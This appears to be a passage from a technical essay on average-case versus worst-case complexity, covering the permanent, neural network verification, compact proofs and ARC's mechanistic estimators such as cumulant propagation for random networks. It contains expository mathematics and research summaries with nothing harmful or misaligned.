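Averaging over circuits removes this difficulty. The program can use the same list of 73,000 random inputs, drawn once and written into it, for every circuit. Under any fixed distribution over circuits, the expected fraction of circuits on which the list gives an error above 0.01 is at most one in a million, so almost any list will do. However, anyone who knows the list can build a circuit that behaves well on those 73,000 inputs and badly on all others. A longer list can work for every circuit of a given size. There are at most $2^{O(s\log s)}$ circuits with $s$ gates, and a random list whose length is proportional to $s \log s$ fails on any given one with probability less than one over that number. Such a list therefore exists, but no fast deterministic way to construct one is known.

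Deciding whether $C$ *ever* outputs 1 is NP-complete, because a logical formula is a kind of circuit. Counting exactly how many inputs give 1 is complete for #P (pronounced "sharp P"), the class of problems that involve counting an instance's short proofs. This appears to be much harder than satisfiability, because Seinosuke Toda proved that a fast algorithm for exact counting would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

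The easy question differs from the hard ones in how much error it allows. If $C$ outputs 1 on a single input, then $p = 2^{-n}$, and for large $n$ the estimate $\hat p = 0$ is within any fixed error, but it gives the wrong answer to "does this ever happen?" An estimate with an error below $2^{-(n+1)}$ can be rounded to the exact count. However, the number of runs needed for sampling grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so reaching that error takes about $4^n$ runs, more than the $2^n$ needed to try every input. Even seeing an output of probability $p$ once, with 95% confidence, takes about $3/p$ runs, or three billion for a one-in-a-billion output.

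Estimating $p$ to within a factor of two is still NP-hard, because the estimate must distinguish zero from every positive value, however small. It isn't much harder than that, though. Larry Stockmeyer showed in the 1980s how to approximate counts this closely using randomness and a subroutine for satisfiability. Requiring the exact value of $p$ adds further difficulty.

| Question about a circuit | For every circuit | On average over circuits |
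|---|---|---|
| Average output to within a fixed error, with random sampling | Easy | Easy |
| The same, without randomness | Open | Easy, with one fixed list of test inputs |
| Does the output 1 ever occur? | NP-complete | Depends on the distribution; often easy to guess and hard to certify |
| Exactly how many inputs give 1? | #P-complete | As hard as the worst case for some counting problems |

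When an output is rare, always answering "never" can be right about nearly every circuit, like the program that prints "unsatisfiable" for random formulas. Making the two answers equally common removes this shortcut, but the problem may still be hard. The planted clique problem is a standard example. Flipping a coin for each possible edge gives a random graph on $n$ vertices. In half of the cases, $k$ random vertices are also all joined to each other, forming a clique. The task is to decide whether a clique was planted. When $k$ is well above $2\log_2 n$, the planted clique is larger than any that is likely to arise by chance, so exhaustive search would find it. When $k$ is also far below $\sqrt n$, researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can.

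Hirahara and Shimizu (2023), in *Hardness Self-Amplification*, proved that the difficulty cannot be confined to a small minority of these graphs. They showed how to turn a polynomial-time algorithm that does slightly but consistently better than guessing on somewhat larger graphs into one that is almost always right on $n$-vertex graphs. If the conjecture is true, the problem is therefore no easier when an algorithm must succeed on only a modest majority of graphs.

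### Verifying neural networks

In formal verification of neural networks, a verifier has to decide whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. Guy Katz and co-authors showed in 2017 that this is NP-complete for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Each ReLU can be on or off, and the network is linear once all the states are fixed. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of states. Katz and co-authors nevertheless verified properties of networks of that size, from an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, by considering a ReLU's two states separately only when they had to.

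Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams worked on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks in the 2025 round. The organisers ran the tools on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to choose their settings before seeing the final test sets. In *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, Wooding (2026) invited teams to a seventh round, set for Lisbon in July 2026.

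A verifier without bugs behaves like an errorless heuristic. It proves the property, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. A proof covers every input in the region, so the guarantee is worst-case over inputs. But how often the verifier finishes depends on the network, and a set of benchmarks is not a probability distribution over networks. A high competition score is therefore good evidence about similar networks, but not an average-case guarantee.

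The regions are usually small too. Most verifiers prove local robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same when one particular input changes slightly. A proof about a network's overall accuracy has to cover all inputs at once, and the bounds then become loose.

### How error terms accumulate in a proof

Suppose two neurons carry the same number $x$, which lies between $-1$ and $1$, and a third neuron subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. A proof that only tracks the range of each neuron has to allow for anything between $-2$ and $2$, because it ignores that the two numbers are equal. Random errors cause a similar problem. If 10,000 small errors of size $e$ have random signs, their sum is typically around $100e$, but a proof has to allow for $10{,}000e$ unless it can show that the errors don't all have the same sign.

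Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, quantified this on the toy transformer mentioned earlier. The network reads four integers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. They chose four because it was the longest sequence for which they could check every input, about 17 million ($64^4$) in total. They trained 151 copies from different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The copies all work in roughly the same way. Each has one attention head, a component that decides how much weight each number in the sequence gets. The weight grows about 3.4-fold with each increase of 1 in the number's value, and the head copies the number with the most weight to the output.

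They wrote 102 proof strategies that use this description to different degrees and ran them on all 151 networks. Each proof guarantees a lower bound on one network's average accuracy over uniformly random inputs. The figures below are means over the 151 training runs.

Checking every input takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy. A much shorter proof uses a convexity property of these networks. To show that the network is right on a sequence, it is enough to show that it is right on simpler sequences containing only the largest number, the last number and at most one other value from the original. The shorter proof takes $2^{25}$ operations, about four million times fewer, and still establishes an accuracy of 95.3%.

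Getting down to $2^{21}$ operations requires bounding parts of the network separately. For example, the proof may combine the worst effect of the last number with the worst effect of the attention head, even if no sequence produces both. The bound falls to 70.2%, and would be 34.9% without a refinement that first separates out each part's average effect and takes the worst case only over the rest.

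The clearest illustration is the attention weights, which depend on a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, leaving four that look like noise. The proof then has to bound how strongly the product of these four could favour one number over another. In the network they examined most closely, the true value is below 1.85. Multiplying the matrices out would show this, but a short proof is meant to avoid that work. Bounding each matrix by the most it can stretch any vector, and multiplying the four results, gives about 43. Another measure of each matrix's size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, takes less computation. It gives roughly 10, 4, 4 and 10, and the resulting bound is 2,732. Each of the four estimates is reasonable on its own, and the error comes from assuming that the worst direction of every matrix lines up with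 the worst direction of the next.

Better methods help only up to a point. One that multiplies out some of the matrices gives 5.67. Another takes time proportional to the number of weights and gives 97. Using it for the attention weights cuts the proved accuracy of that network from about 64% to 29%. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why noise fails to build up across layers. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones about the typical case. The Alignment Research Center's estimate for this model does this by roughly following the $2^{25}$-operation proof but approximating the error terms instead of bounding them.

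Loose bounds are still informative, because a proof that relies on a wrong explanation gives a noticeably poor bound. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers 100 small networks trained to combine permutations of five objects. A proof based on one explanation of how they work gave a bound near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. The researchers then found specific ways in which many of the networks with a 0% bound departed from the explanation. The average bound over training runs is about 50%, although no individual network has a bound near that value.

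Later work tries to avoid writing each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) starts from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that learns to describe a model's activity in many layers as a combination of a few "features" from a shared dictionary. If $\varepsilon_l$ is a bound on how far this description is from the model's true activity at layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l,$$

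where $K_l$ is the most that layer $l$ can stretch a difference between two inputs, and $\tau_l$ is the new error that the layer adds. With $K_l = 2$ throughout, ten layers multiply an early error by 1,024, even if the real network would shrink it. For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gives useful bounds within single layers of one type but none for the model as a whole. Much of $\tau_l$ comes from features that act on the same neuron. The researchers reduced these interactions by penalising them while training the crosscoder, but the errors are still too large for a proof about the full model.

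### A problem that averaging does not make easier

All these proofs struggle with error terms. For some problems that demand exact answers, being right about most instances is no easier than being right about all of them. The standard example is the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix $A$,

$$\operatorname{perm}(A) = \sum_{\sigma} a_{1\sigma(1)}\,a_{2\sigma(2)}\cdots a_{n\sigma(n)},$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all $n!$ ways to pick one entry from each row and column. The formula is that of the determinant without the minus signs. Without them, the usual shortcuts for determinants fail, and Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent is #P-complete even when all entries are 0 or 1.

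Richard Lipton found a simple way to compute any permanent with an algorithm that works only on most matrices. Do all arithmetic modulo a prime $q$ larger than $n+1$. Given a matrix $A$, draw a uniformly random matrix $R$ and consider

$$f(t) = \operatorname{perm}(A + tR).$$

Each term of the permanent multiplies $n$ entries, and each entry of $A + tR$ is linear in $t$. So $f$ is a polynomial of degree at most $n$, and its values at $t = 1, 2, \ldots, n+1$ determine it. The answer we want is $f(0) = \operatorname{perm}(A)$.

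For every nonzero $t$, the matrix $A + tR$ is uniformly random, whatever $A$ is. If a heuristic is wrong on at most a fraction $1/(3(n+1))$ of matrices, the chance that it is wrong on at least one of the $n+1$ matrices is at most $1/3$. This bound holds even though the matrices are related to each other, because it only adds up their individual chances of failure. Repeating the procedure with fresh random matrices and taking the most common answer makes the chance of error negligible.

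A small case modulo 7 shows the procedure at work:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix}2&5\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The permanents of $A+R$, $A+2R$ and $A+3R$ are 0, 5 and 4. For a polynomial of degree at most 2, $f(0) = 3f(1) - 3f(2) + f(3)$, which gives $0 - 15 + 4 = -11$, or 3 modulo 7. Calculating the permanent of $A$ directly gives $1\cdot 4 + 2\cdot 3 = 10$, which is also 3 modulo 7.

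Goldreich and Rothblum (2019), in *Worst-case to Average-case reductions for subclasses of P*, point out that Lipton's proof tacitly assumes one fixed $q$ for each matrix size, a gap that later authors closed. They also extend this style of argument to much easier problems that count local patterns, such as groups of $t$ mutually connected vertices in a graph. An algorithm that solves a suitable problem of this kind on 76% of instances yields an almost equally fast algorithm that solves the original problem on every instance.

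Matrix multiplication behaves in the same way, by an even shorter argument. To multiply $A$ and $B$ over a finite field, draw random matrices $R$ and $S$ and use

$$AB = (A+R)(B+S) - (A+R)S - R(B+S) + RS.$$

Each of the four products on the right involves a uniformly random pair of matrices, so an algorithm that rarely fails on random pairs can be used to multiply any pair. Hirahara and Shimizu showed that an algorithm that succeeds on only a small fraction $\epsilon$ of pairs is also enough, with the running time increasing by little more than a factor of $1/\epsilon$.

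Lipton's argument needs exact values. Its weights in the small example are 3, $-3$ and 1. In general, the weights' absolute values add up to $2^{n+1}-1$, so for $n = 20$, small errors in the 21 values could grow by a factor of about two million. Modulo a prime, "small error" has no clear meaning.

Estimating the permanent gets easier if we ask only for a small mean squared error over random matrices with entries $+1$ and $-1$. The permanent is then a sum of $n!$ terms, each $+1$ or $-1$. Its mean is 0 and its mean square is $n!$, so always guessing 0 has a mean squared error of $n!$. For $n = 20$, the typical error is about 1.6 billion for a sum of 2.4 billion billion terms. The presumption of independence leads to the same guess, because without a known relation between the terms, we should expect them to cancel.

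Sampling does far worse than guessing 0. Averaging $m$ randomly chosen terms and scaling up gives a mean squared error of about $(n!)^2/m$, so it takes about $n!$ samples to match the guess. A better sampling formula reduces the error to $n^n/m$, but for $n = 20$ it still needs 43 million samples to match the guess, and the best exact formula takes less computation than that. So guessing 0 without looking at the matrix is more accurate than either kind of sampling with any practical number of samples.

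Finding a much better estimate than 0 may again be hard. Scott Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov conjectured in 2011 that for random matrices with Gaussian entries, estimating the squared size of the permanent to within a small fraction of $n!$ is #P-hard on average. Nobody has proved this. If it is true, a precise estimate remains about as hard as before, even though relaxing the demand makes a crude one trivial.

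### When the average equals the worst case

Some distributions also cancel the benefit of averaging. Levin's argument about errors used one that gives $x$ a probability of about $2^{-K(x)}$, where $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest description of $x$. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, proved a corresponding result about running time. For any algorithm that always halts, the average time under this "universal" distribution is within a constant factor of the worst-case time.

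The reason is that the slowest instance has a short description, namely "the first instance of size $n$ on which this algorithm takes longest". To turn this into a proof, write $m(x) = 2^{-K(x)}$, and let $x_n$ be this slowest instance, $T(n)$ the time it takes and $a_n$ the total of $m(x)$ over all instances of size $n$. Consider a second distribution $P$ that moves the whole weight $a_n$ onto $x_n$. A program can approximate $P$ from below, and the universal distribution dominates every distribution with this property, so $P(x) \le c\,m(x)$ for some constant $c$. In particular, $m(x_n) \ge a_n/c$. Writing $t(x)$ for the time on instance $x$, the average over instances of size $n$ is

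$$\frac{1}{a_n}\sum_{|x|=n} m(x)\,t(x) \;\ge\; \frac{m(x_n)}{a_n}\,T(n) \;\ge\; \frac{T(n)}{c}.$$

Quicksort sorts a randomly ordered list of $n$ items in about $n\log n$ steps but takes about $n^2$ on its worst lists, which are typically already sorted or nearly so. The universal distribution gives sorted lists high probability because they are easy to describe, so the average number of steps under that distribution rises to the order of $n^2$.

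Matos (2009), in *Average case, worst case and the universal distribution*, gives a counting argument for the same point. Suppose an algorithm takes $2^n$ steps on bad instances and $n$ on good ones, and its average time under the uniform distribution is proportional to $n$. Then there can be at most about $n$ bad instances of size $n$. We can describe one by giving $n$ and its place on the list of bad instances, which takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits. Its universal probability is therefore around $1/n^2$, so the average time under the universal distribution is at least about $2^n/n^2$.

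Li and Vitanyi suggest that the worst case therefore matters more in practice than people think, because real instances come from some computable process and the universal distribution approximates every such process. This argument is weaker than it sounds. The approximation is good for *typical* draws from a process, including uniformly random strings, but the high average comes from atypical instances, on which the two distributions can differ enormously. The constant $c$ is also a problem because it grows exponentially with the length of the shortest program for $P$. A 200-bit program would allow the average to be smaller than the worst case by a factor of about $10^{60}$.

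No program can sample from the universal distribution exactly. In *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, Antunes and Fortnow (2005) studied a version that counts only descriptions from which a program can quickly reconstruct the instance. Under a plausible hardness assumption, this version plays the same role for samplable distributions as the original does for computable ones.

For explanations, the analogous worst instance would be "the first network on which this estimator is off by more than 0.1". This network has a short description, so an estimator that is accurate on average over networks weighted by simplicity must also be accurate on it. But finding the network could take longer than any training run. Random Gaussian weights would almost never produce it, and there is no obvious reason why training would.

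### What is known for NP

Nobody knows an argument like Lipton's for satisfiability, and a problem that is hard in the worst case can be much easier on average. Around 1980, Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi designed a cryptosystem that is NP-hard to break, meaning that an algorithm that breaks it for every key could be used to solve satisfiability. Abraham Lempel then showed how to break it for most keys.

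Building on a proof by Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006) explain in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* why an argument in Lipton's style is unlikely to work here. Suppose some reduction decides whether any given formula is satisfiable by using the answers to $q$ random questions about satisfiability, and the distribution of the questions does not depend on the formula. A powerful but untrusted prover could then convince a sceptic that a formula is *un*satisfiable. The sceptic runs the reduction $k$ times and sends the prover all $kq$ questions. The prover must answer them and supply a satisfying setting with every "yes", so it can lie only by saying "no" when the correct answer is "yes".

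The sceptic also knows in advance what fraction of such questions should have the answer "yes". The questions don't depend on the formula, so this fraction is the same for all formulas of a given size. By the laws of chance, the number of true "yes" answers will be within about $q\sqrt{k}$ of its expected value, so a prover who told many more lies than that would be caught. With $q = 10$ and $k = 1{,}000{,}000$, about 10,000 lies could go unnoticed. Those lies can spoil at most 10,000 of the million runs, so the majority still gives the right answer.

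Unsatisfiable formulas would have short, checkable proofs of a kind, with a little extra information for each formula size. This would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its third level, which few researchers believe happens. Bogdanov and Trevisan's barrier also covers questions that depend on the formula. So unless the hierarchy collapses, no reduction that fixes its questions in advance can base the security of one-way functions on the worst-case hardness of an NP-complete problem.

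Two known approaches partly get around this obstacle. The first is to start from a problem that is probably not NP-complete. Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that solving certain random problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) would yield approximate solutions to a lattice problem in the worst case. Much of modern cryptography relies on such results. The second is to use more than the average-case algorithm's answers. Shuichi Hirahara's 2018 proof, for the problem of approximating how far a string can be compressed, also uses the fact that the algorithm is efficient. His 2021 theorem, described earlier, covers the whole polynomial hierarchy but does not guarantee a polynomial-time algorithm for the worst case.

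### Commonsense reasoning without a distribution

Every average so far requires an agreed distribution over instances, and a field may not have one. In 1980 Raymond Reiter proposed default logic to formalise commonsense rules such as "if something is a bird, and nothing known contradicts it, conclude that it flies". Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that deciding what follows from such rules is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so it is probably even harder than satisfiability. Using Levin's theory to study whether it is easier on average would require a distribution over reasoning problems, each made up of facts, rules and a question. Researchers generated artificial test problems, but it is doubtful that they ever agreed on a distribution that represents everyday reasoning. Probabilistic readings of defaults do not supply one either. Ernest Adams and later Judea Pearl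 read "birds fly" as the statement that a bird flies with a probability arbitrarily close to 1, and on their reading a conclusion follows only if it is highly probable under every distribution that makes the rules highly probable. Fahiem Bacchus, Adam Grove, Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller did pick a single distribution in the 1990s, by treating all possible worlds that fit the known facts as equally likely. But this is a distribution over worlds for a fixed set of facts and rules, which corresponds to an average over inputs to one circuit. It does not give the probability that a reasoner will face one set of rules rather than another, so it cannot be used to determine whether typical commonsense problems are easy. Pearl's approach did make reasoning easier, since a modest number of satisfiability tests is enough to decide what follows, but it did so by changing what counts as a valid conclusion,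 and the improvement holds in the worst case.

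## Estimating the average output of random networks

If we run a network on $N$ random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error of this estimate of its average output is the variance of a single output divided by $N$. This holds for every network, so ARC's matching sampling principle uses it as the standard that mechanistic estimators are expected to meet in the same computing time. Most of ARC's results so far are for networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to explain.

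### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center starts with a version that turns out to be too easy. For every architecture $M$ there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$ such that, for all parameters $\theta$ (the weights, if $M$ is a neural network), there is advice $\pi$ no longer than a constant times the length of $\theta$, such that for every $\varepsilon > 0$:

1. $\mathbb{G}_M(\theta, \pi, \varepsilon)$ runs in time $O(\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2)$, which is about the time of $1/\varepsilon^2$ forward passes (runs of the network on a single input).
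2. Its squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$.
3. It is mechanistic.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimator can take as long as about 10,000 runs. A circuit that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs has a variance of about 0.25, so the permitted error is about $0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$, which is just small enough to tell 0.49 from 0.5.

But the advice can simply contain the answer, since the average output is one number and the advice can be as long as the network's weights. The estimator then meets the first two conditions by copying out that number, without using any structure.

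ARC's repair is to split the input in two. The network now computes $M_\theta(c, x)$, where $c$ is a random "context", and the estimator has to give the average over $x$ for whichever $c$ comes up. The second condition becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

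The advice may depend on $\theta$ but not on $c$. A context of 100 bits allows about $10^{30}$ different averages, far too many to list, so the advice has to contain information that helps estimate all of them.

| Quantity | What the principle demands | May the advice depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture $M$ | Success for every one | Yes |
| Parameters $\theta$ | Success for every choice | Yes |
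| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Success for every value | No |
| Context $c$ | Small squared error on average | No |
| Input $x$ | The average over $x$ is the quantity to estimate | No |

So the principle is worst-case over networks, with the large concession that each network comes with its own advice, and average-case over contexts. (The version described earlier, in which a second algorithm follows the training run, is average-case over training runs as well.)

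ARC considers accuracy on every context $c$ too much to ask, and the complexity theory in the previous section supports that view. For example, $M$ might read $c$ as the code of a program and run that program on $x$. Accuracy for every $c$ would then mean accuracy for every program, with no advice about any of them.

Requiring accuracy only on average over $c$ is still a strong demand if $\varepsilon$ can go to zero. If a particular program has probability $p$, and $V$ is the average variance on the right-hand side, then the squared error on that program is at most $\varepsilon^2 V/p$. This goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, so the estimator must eventually get every program right. That may take a very long time, because a particular 1,000-bit program has a probability of around $2^{-1000}$. ARC expects that such an estimator would have to search systematically for structure, because it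 isn't given an explanation.

### What "mechanistic" excludes

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example of how a mechanistic estimator differs from sampling. In the example, the estimator's advice suggests an average of 0 and contains nothing else useful. The estimator runs the network on 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets the output 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator should return $100/2^n$, because it has no structural reason to extrapolate from those 100 outputs to the rest.

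When a problem has no parameters and only the context varies, an estimator with a suitable fixed list of $1/\varepsilon^2$ test inputs written into it, like the program in the previous section, satisfies the first two conditions for that $\varepsilon$ without any explanation. Only the third condition disqualifies it, and that condition depends on the undefined word "mechanistic". Until someone defines the word, nobody can prove the principle in the sense that ARC intends. ARC replies that its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are firm enough to guide research.

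Mechanistic estimators may run the network on some inputs, as long as there is a reason to. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but only the first ten affect the output, and it happens to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten. The advice should include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. The 49% has no further explanation, but the advice can leave it out because the estimator can find it by checking all 1,024 cases.

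This example also shows why ARC only aims to *match* sampling in general. If there is time for just 512 checks, the estimator can check 512 different cases and guess 50/50 for the rest, for a typical error of 0.011. Sampling 512 random inputs gives a typical error of 0.022, because it sometimes repeats a case and extrapolates from the cases it has checked to the rest. So the mechanistic estimator is more accurate, but not by much. ARC hopes that an estimator that is never less accurate than sampling will be much more accurate on highly structured networks. That would need separate evidence, because an estimator could match sampling on every network without ever beating it.

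Wu and colleagues conjecture even more broadly that a mechanistic method can match *any* estimation procedure if the method has access to the process that selected the network's parameters. If this is true, we could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning from the rules of chess and the networks' strategies, without having them play. They call this conjecture bold, which seems right.

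### Half-spaces and other random products

ARC's first test case was a single layer. Given $k$ random directions $v_1, \ldots, v_k$ in $n$-dimensional space, the task is to estimate the probability that a random vector $x$ has a nonnegative dot product with all of them. Each direction cuts space into two halves, so this probability is the fraction of space that lies in the intersection of $k$ half-spaces. It is also the probability that all $k$ neurons in a one-layer ReLU network are active. The directions are the context $c$, and there is no advice.

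The presumption of independence gives $2^{-k}$. To improve on this, replace the sharp yes/no function of each half-space with a smooth approximation. For Gaussian $x$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, the best linear approximation is

$$\mathbf{1}[v\cdot x \ge 0] \approx \frac12 + \frac{v \cdot x}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

Multiplying two of these and averaging over $x$ gives $\frac14 + \frac{v_1\cdot v_2}{2\pi}$. If the directions are 60 degrees apart, their dot product is $1/2$ and the estimate is 0.330. The true value is $1/3$, and treating the two as independent would have given 0.25.

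Multiplying together the approximations for many half-spaces produces polynomials of ever higher degree. ARC's algorithm therefore multiplies in one half-space at a time and replaces each product with its best approximation of degree at most $d$, where $d$ is the largest whole number with $n^d \le 1/\varepsilon^2$. In 100 dimensions, with as much time as a million samples would take, the algorithm can use cubic polynomials. Finding the best approximation by ordinary regression would take time proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, which is slower than sampling. ARC reduced this to $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, by writing the polynomials in the Hermite basis, which is suited to Gaussian variables.

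ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (May 2026) generalises the method to averages of products $F(c_1,x)\cdots F(c_k,x)$ with random $c_1,\ldots,c_k$. ARC calls its algorithms deduction–projection estimators because they alternate between multiplying in the next factor exactly (deduction) and simplifying the result so that it doesn't grow exponentially (projection).

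The simplifying step relies on the average-case assumption. Let $g$ be the product so far and $f$ the product of the remaining factors, so the target is the average of $f(x)g(x)$. Some components of $g$ will hardly affect this average. We can know the distribution of $f$ without computing $f$ itself, because the remaining $c_i$ are random draws from a known source. From this distribution, we can calculate which components a typical $f$ picks up most strongly, keep those and drop the rest. The strongest component dropped then bounds the mean squared error. This bound would be no use for an $f$ chosen with knowledge of which components were dropped.

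The same method estimates how many settings of the variables satisfy a random formula with three conditions per clause. ARC reports that its algorithms roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on half-spaces and random formulas, but are further behind sampling on the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones. If the entries are $+1$ and $-1$ instead, guessing 0 is enough to match sampling, as explained earlier. One of ARC's algorithms for formulas writes each factor as a sum of a few simple waves. It needs only the signs of the waves to be random, so an adversary may choose their sizes.

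### Cumulant propagation

In a network with several layers, each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the estimator has to track the distribution of activations. Cumulant propagation describes that distribution with summary statistics called cumulants. Christiano and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, and simpler versions that track only means and variances go back at least to work by Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton in 1999.

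First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. For three quantities with mean zero, the third-order cumulant is the average of their product, $\mathbb{E}[XYZ]$. It can reflect relationships that covariances miss. Let $X$ and $Y$ be independent and equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $Z = XY$. Every pair among the three is independent, so all covariances are zero, and an estimator that uses only means, variances and covariances would give a probability of $1/8$ that all three equal $+1$. The true probability is $1/4$, because $Z$ is $+1$ whenever $X$ and $Y$ both are. The third-order cumulant is 1.

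In general, cumulants satisfy a formula that builds every average of a product out of them:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_1\cdots X_k] = \sum_{\pi}\prod_{S\in\pi}\kappa[X_i : i \in S],$$

where $\pi$ now runs over all ways to divide $X_1,\ldots,X_k$ into groups. With $k=2$ this is $\mathbb{E}[XY] = \kappa[X]\kappa[Y] + \kappa[X,Y]$, the presumption of independence plus a correction. For a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero, so the higher orders measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

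The estimator starts from the input distribution. Here the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, so every variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0. The estimator then goes through the network one layer at a time.

Multiplying by the weights is easy and involves no approximation. If $Z_a = \sum_i W_{ai}X_i$, then

$$\kappa[Z_a, Z_b] = \sum_{i,j} W_{ai}W_{bj}\,\kappa[X_i,X_j],$$

and the same pattern works at every order, with one factor of $W$ for each index.

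The activation function is harder. Take a ReLU neuron with weights 3 and 4 on two independent standard Gaussian inputs. Its pre-activation (the weighted sum before the ReLU) is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $9 + 16 = 25$, so its standard deviation is 5. The ReLU sets the negative half to zero. The mean of the output is

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1.99,$$

and its mean square is half of 25, so the variance is $12.5 - 1.99^2 \approx 8.5$.

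To find how this neuron's output varies with another's, the estimator expands the ReLU in Hermite polynomials. For a pre-activation $z$ with standard deviation 5, the expansion begins

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \approx 1.99 + 0.5\,z + 0.04\,(z^2 - 25).$$

Truncating the series at any degree gives the best approximation of that degree in mean squared error. The approximation is crude at individual points (at $z=0$ it gives about 1 instead of 0), but it estimates averages well. For example, if a second neuron has weights 5 and 0, the covariance of the two pre-activations is $3\times5 + 4\times0 = 15$. The linear term of the expansion then contributes 3.75 to the covariance of the outputs and the quadratic term 0.72, for a total of 4.47, compared with the exact value of 4.49.

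Most pairs of neurons in a wide random network are much less correlated than this. The typical correlation is of the order of $1/\sqrt n$ for width $n$, or $1/16$ at width 256. The quadratic term is then about 2% of the linear term, and one can often omit it.

This shortcut fails when a neuron is paired with itself. Its correlation with itself is 1 at any width, and the linear term alone gives a variance of 6.25 instead of 8.5. Wu and colleagues therefore use a separate method for cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once, also expanding powers of the activation function. When the maximum order is odd, they keep one extra number that summarises the next order up. When they removed these two refinements, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

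Finally, the estimator must truncate, discarding all cumulants above some maximum order $K$, because there are about $n^K$ cumulants of order $K$. At width 256, there are about 17 million of order three and over four billion of order four.

### What Wu and colleagues proved and measured

Wu and colleagues' May 2026 paper studies networks with $L$ hidden layers of width $n$. The weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, a standard way to initialise ReLU networks. One forward pass takes time proportional to $n^2$, so sampling reaches a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$.

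They prove that basic cumulant propagation also reaches a mean squared error of $O(\varepsilon^2)$ in time $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$. Their second theorem improves the time to $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$, a factor of $n$ faster than sampling, if $\varepsilon^2 = O(1/n^2)$.

The condition follows from how much computation each order takes. Ignoring constants, tracking cumulants up to order $K$ gives an error of $1/n^K$ and takes as much computation as $n^{K-1}$ forward passes, with which sampling would reach an error of only $1/n^{K-1}$. If the target error is exactly $1/n^K$, tracking cumulants therefore takes $n$ times less computation than sampling. If the target is slightly smaller, the estimator has to go up an order, which takes $n$ times as much computation and removes the advantage. Across all $\varepsilon$, the estimator is therefore only guaranteed to match sampling, not beat it. The faster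 version stores the highest-order cumulants as products of smaller tables, which reduces computation by a factor of $n$ from the third order upwards. This only helps when the target is small enough to need the third order, hence the condition. At width 256, the condition covers accuracies for which sampling would need roughly 65,000 runs or more.

The theorems also require a fixed depth as the width grows, polynomial activation functions (Wu and colleagues believe this requirement is avoidable), and an $\varepsilon$ that does not shrink faster than every power of $1/n$. Because the error is averaged over random weights, up to 1% of networks may have a squared error more than 100 times the mean, with no indication of which ones.

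Theorems about large $n$ do not determine what happens at any particular width, so the experiments matter. Wu and colleagues ran their algorithms on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, between 2 and 12 hidden layers and maximum orders from 1 to 4, using five random seeds for each configuration. They estimated the true averages from $2^{34}$ samples, about 17 billion. They divided each squared error by the variance of a single output, so the expected error of sampling with $N$ runs is exactly $1/N$.

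At width 256 the results depend strongly on depth:

| Hidden layers | Faster versions of cumulant propagation against sampling, for equal computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | Error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Behind sampling once the maximum order reaches 4 |

With four hidden layers, the lead held across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than chance would, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. Two other common activation functions gave results similar to those for ReLU. In narrow networks, however, raising the maximum order sometimes made the estimates worse.

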